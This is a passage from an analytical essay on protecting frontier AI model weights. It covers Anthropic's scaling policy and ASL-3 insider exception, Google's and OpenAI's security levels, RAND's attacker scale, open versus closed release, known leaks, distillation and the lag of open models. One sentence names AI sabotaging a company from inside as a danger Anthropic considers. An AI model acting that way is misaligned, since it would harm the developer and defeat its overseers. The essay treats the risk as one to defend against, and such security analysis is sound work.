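Anthropic's reason is that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It promises to delay its work if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors have strong protections and it needs time to match them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that this leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic judges its own arguments. Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023, defends a looser promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that a company will try hard to meet a public standard if falling short would be embarrassing, even when the standard isn't binding. That may work for a research project with a deadline, but it is less likely to work when security would make the company fall behind its competitors,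 which is the case Stein-Perlman was worried about.

A narrower dispute concerns ASL-3, the security standard that Anthropic adopted in 2025 and still promises to maintain or improve on. Shortly before adopting it, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic couldn't have met the standard without this change. The exception probably covers many employees, and a hacker who takes over one of their accounts can do whatever the employee could.

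Anthropic answered that ASL-3 addresses the danger of large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to make weapons. It argued that these people are more likely to get such access through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. The other danger it had in mind was AI sabotaging the company from inside, which requires no theft. This is a reasonable answer about disloyal employees, but it does not deal with hijacked accounts. The exception may also cover more than a small number of people if it extends to technicians at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models in their own data centres. Anthropic now recommends that the industry protect against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, once AI can automate research.

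Google names more definite security levels but leaves itself room to depart from them. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) recommends SL4 for AI that can fully replace any of its teams working on AI, and SL3 for AI that has substantially sped up progress. Google accepts SL3 for the latter partly because it expects the speed-up to come from combining models with a company's working methods, which a thief would not get by stealing the weights. For models that could help with biological or cyber attacks, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals to SL2. It may accept weaker security if similar models elsewhere are less well protected, and it says SL4 will do much good only if the whole field adopts it. Google uses RAND's levels to describe its goals without committing to RAND's lists of measures, so "SL4" need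 not mean four layers of defence or any other particular measure. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the stronger protection against misuse but criticises Google for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

OpenAI's policy was the vaguest of the three in Stein-Perlman's comparison. It described a "High" standard without naming the attackers it should stop, and left a "Critical" standard for later. Stein-Perlman judged "High" to be about SL2 or slightly better.

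*Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, September 2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI had reached OpenAI's private code during security testing. The break-in raises a problem for RAND's scale, which ranks attackers largely by how many skilled people and how much money they have. If AI can do more of a hacker's work, small groups may soon manage attacks that RAND expected only from large ones, and a company that met SL3 in 2024 might have to do considerably more to keep out the same criminals.

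## What security has to do with open and closed release

A developer that publishes its weights doesn't need most of the measures in RAND's security levels. RAND says that once a model is public, there is "no longer value in securing specific copies of it". It thinks the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. People have drawn opposite conclusions about how security bears on that decision. Some longtermists think a developer needs security before it can have a release policy at all. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has argued that security is so poor that American companies are better off publishing.

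### Why security might have to come first

No single text sets out the longtermists' argument in full. This is a reconstruction from several of them:

1. Nobody can recall weights once other people have copies, whether the developer published them or a thief took them.
2. A developer may want to delay release, let selected testers in early, sell access while keeping the weights, or never release the model. All these policies assume that the developer decides who holds the weights.
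3. If the developer can't keep thieves out, a thief makes that decision instead.
4. A developer therefore needs good security before it can follow any policy except immediate publication.

Few people dispute that publishing a model's weights is permanent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. They also list seven grades of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat websites and programming interfaces, to models published with all their code and data. A developer can move from the closed grades to the open ones at any time, but it can't move back. Guarding the weights lets the developer keep that choice, even if it expects to publish eventually.

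Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 Task Force's mission in these terms, as creating "optionality" for AI companies. Ladish made a related point in 2022, after a reader doubted that anyone could stop the strongest states from stealing at least a company's source code and suggested relying on treaties or deterrence instead. Ladish called this an open question well worth testing, because if nobody can secure the development of artificial general intelligence, that "cuts off a lot of potential alignment strategies". One such strategy is for a company to stop making its models stronger until it has learned to control them.

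The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, claims that "a safe future routes through strong security and containment". This goes further than the reconstructed argument, which shows that withholding a model requires security but not that withholding is safer than publishing. Someone who thinks every model should be public could therefore accept all four steps.

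The argument also treats security as something a developer either has or lacks, but how much security a developer needs depends on how long it wants to wait.

If thieves have the same chance *p* of taking the weights each month, the chance that the developer still has the only copies after *n* months is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

- If *p* is 5%, a three-month delay succeeds with a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%, and a one-year delay with 0.95¹², or about 54%.
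- If *p* is 1%, a one-year delay succeeds with a probability of 0.99¹², or about 89%, and a five-year delay with 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

These figures are invented, and real attackers would probably concentrate on whichever model had just become worth stealing. Still, a developer with mediocre security can often keep a model secure through a short delay before release, while one that never wants to release a model needs very good security for years.

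### Zuckerberg's argument from espionage

The claim that a thief decides who holds the weights is also a little too strong, since a thief may not share them. This matters for an argument Zuckerberg made in a 2024 open letter, published alongside a new set of Meta's open-weight Llama models. According to Time, Zuckerberg argued that China is good at espionage and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it from stealing their weights. Ladish would accept that premise. Zuckerberg went on to argue that if American companies kept their models closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would probably have the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without. He concluded that closing models "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies".

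Andrea Miotti, who runs the AI safety group Control AI, replied that Zuckerberg admits the technology is easy to steal, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". This doesn't fully answer Zuckerberg's argument, which is that adversaries will get the model either way, so keeping it closed would deprive only honest users.

A better reply is that publication gives the model to many people who could never have stolen it, including criminals, terrorists and governments with weak hacking services. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself. Theft is also only likely, not certain as publication is. Poor security therefore narrows the difference between closed and open models, but a large difference remains.

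That difference matters a lot for misuse by small groups, because a state that steals a model has little reason to help them. It matters much less for the danger that worries Ladish most, in which a rival uses a stolen model to overtake a more careful developer. A state with strong AI companies of its own is the most likely rival and may also be the most likely thief. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore more persuasive to someone worried mainly about a race with China than to someone worried mainly about terrorism.

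Zuckerberg's answer on misuse was that governments and large companies have more computing power than criminals, so if everyone has similar models, the larger players can keep the smaller ones in check. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that some of the larger players are authoritarian states, and that countries with few resources would be the most exposed. Miotti added that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to reach people. Zuckerberg's answer is more plausible for software, which defenders can repair quickly, than for disease.

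Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to models that a company can't protect. If the SL5 Task Force reaches its goal, companies may be able to prevent China from stealing a 2029 model, and the argument would no longer be a reason to publish it.

Zuckerberg has since become more selective. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected Meta to be careful about which models it opened. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company mixed open and closed releases over the following year. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

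In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day, Zuckerberg argues for openness mainly as a way to balance power. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. But he promises to release only "some" open models, and Meta's board will approve the safety criteria and check each release against them.

The essay does not repeat the argument from espionage, and parts of it would make little sense if theft were inevitable. Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", yet a theft could eliminate that lead overnight. He also wants companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that its engineers can repair critical systems before public release. The engineers lose that head start if someone steals an unfinished version, and every copy the government holds must also be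 guarded. The board's power to block a release also achieves little if the blocked model leaks.

### Security before publication

Any developer that tests a model before publishing it has to protect its weights from theft until then. RAND suggests that companies could protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. OpenAI, for example, tested a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss before release. If the results had been alarming, OpenAI could have cancelled the release, but this would have achieved little if someone had already stolen the weights. Theft of the altered version would also have been worse than theft of the original.

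Tampering is another reason for a publisher to care about security. Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone who builds on an open-weight model inherits its flaws, and that the developer can't make them install a corrected version. An attacker who secretly altered a model before publication could therefore affect its users for years, whereas a company that runs a closed model can replace it for everyone at once.

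Several known leaks happened before a general release or while access was still limited. In August 2022, the image generator Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on the message board 4chan before its release date, and users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it (AI Incident Database, *Incident 314*). The developers were about to publish the model anyway, so the leak only made it public slightly earlier, and most of the harm would probably have followed the official release.

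Meta lost more control when its first Llama model leaked in 2023. In the interview with Filan, Ladish called the leak predictable, because someone among thousands of researchers was likely to pass the weights on, and thought Meta had probably known this. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that approached the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. RAND cites both leaks and thinks at least one, and perhaps both, involved a model that was then among the world's best.

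Bengio and colleagues, however, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is compatible with the earlier statement, because Meta had given researchers the Llama weights and nobody had to break in. The record supports the lesson that a company that wants to release a model in stages should let early users query it without giving them the weights, but this lesson is too narrow to make the case for SL5.

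Two incidents in 2026 exposed things other than model weights. In March Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that a group of users gained access to the model in April by guessing where it was located. Anthropic was then offering Mythos only to selected organisations, so this was a failure of staged access. But a company can shut out people who are using a model on its own systems, whereas Meta could not stop people who had downloaded Llama from using it.

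### Other ways for abilities to spread

Guarding weights achieves less if rivals can get the same abilities by other means. When Ladish and Heim published their post in 2022, one reader agreed that state hackers are extremely hard to stop but doubted that this mattered much, because very little of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage. Another asked which secrets were worth keeping, given that companies described their methods in detailed papers and outsiders had built good imitations of GPT-3. Ladish agreed that leading companies published a lot of their research and thought this was irresponsible of many of them, but saw the norms slowly changing.

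The objection was a fair description of research in 2022. It applies less to weights, and the reader who raised it added that misaligned AIs obviously should not leak. It also weakens as companies publish less, because a rival then has to steal what they withhold, rediscover it or hire someone who knows it.

Hiring is often an easy way to get an AI company's secrets. Brundage notes that people move between these companies all the time and take secrets with them. In July 2026 RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to its report on weights that covers the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 ways for attackers to get at such insights, compared with 38 for weights in the earlier report. Some insights are compact enough to steal through a brief conversation or a look at someone's screen, and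 no limit on outgoing data will stop that.

Their main remedy is to divide up knowledge so that few people or computers hold a complete insight. They propose five levels of protection for five classes of attacker. The lower two mostly extend ordinary good practice, and the middle one adds formal classification and precautions against insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Few researchers would put up with this, which supports Brundage's view that weights are the more realistic thing to protect. This is awkward for Ladish, who thinks a thief with the source code is probably more dangerous than one with only the weights.

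But ideas are much less useful without computing power. In leaked remarks to investors, Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's AI chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Stolen weights would let a company skip training. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A country short of chips may therefore gain more from stealing weights than ideas, although it would still need many chips to serve millions of users.

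Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, requires no break-in, because the copier can pose as an ordinary customer. In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). By September three American security agencies had accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Transformer notes that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

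Brundage disagrees with those who think distillation makes guarding weights pointless, because copies can fall short of the original and some attackers will therefore still want the weights. Distillation also requires the model's outputs. A company can't easily keep these from copiers while it sells access to the model, but outsiders can't distil a model that they can't query. Thiergart and colleagues include outputs in what an SL5 network should protect. They have in mind a company that keeps its best model for its own research, so a rival would have to get inside the network to copy it.

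A rival can also wait for an open-weight model that is nearly as good as the closed one. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, though one chart they use shows a lag of about a year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the gap as "only several months". Both figures rest on estimates from 2025, so the gap may have changed. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the US.

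The lag limits what a thief gains. If open-weight models are six months behind, someone who steals a leading model gets roughly what they could have downloaded for free six months later. The theft may still be worth preventing, since Karnofsky's case for security needs it to gain only some months. But the protection runs out as open models catch up, and the company has to start again with each new model. Benchmark averages can also hide bigger gaps in particular skills, such as Kimi K3's shortfall in the British and American hacking test.

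How far open models lag behind closed ones depends partly on security. If open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation, blocking it would put them further behind. If someone stole the best closed model and published it, the lag would briefly fall to zero.

Bengio and colleagues write that an open release is commonly judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By this test, the theft of a model only slightly better than the best open one does little harm. They warn that many small increases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable. Ladish accepts the test for misuse but told Filan that such discussions tend to leave out the most important question, whether published weights will eventually help someone build a far more powerful system. Ladish admits this is harder to reason about, because one also has to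 explain why the leading companies had not built such a system first.
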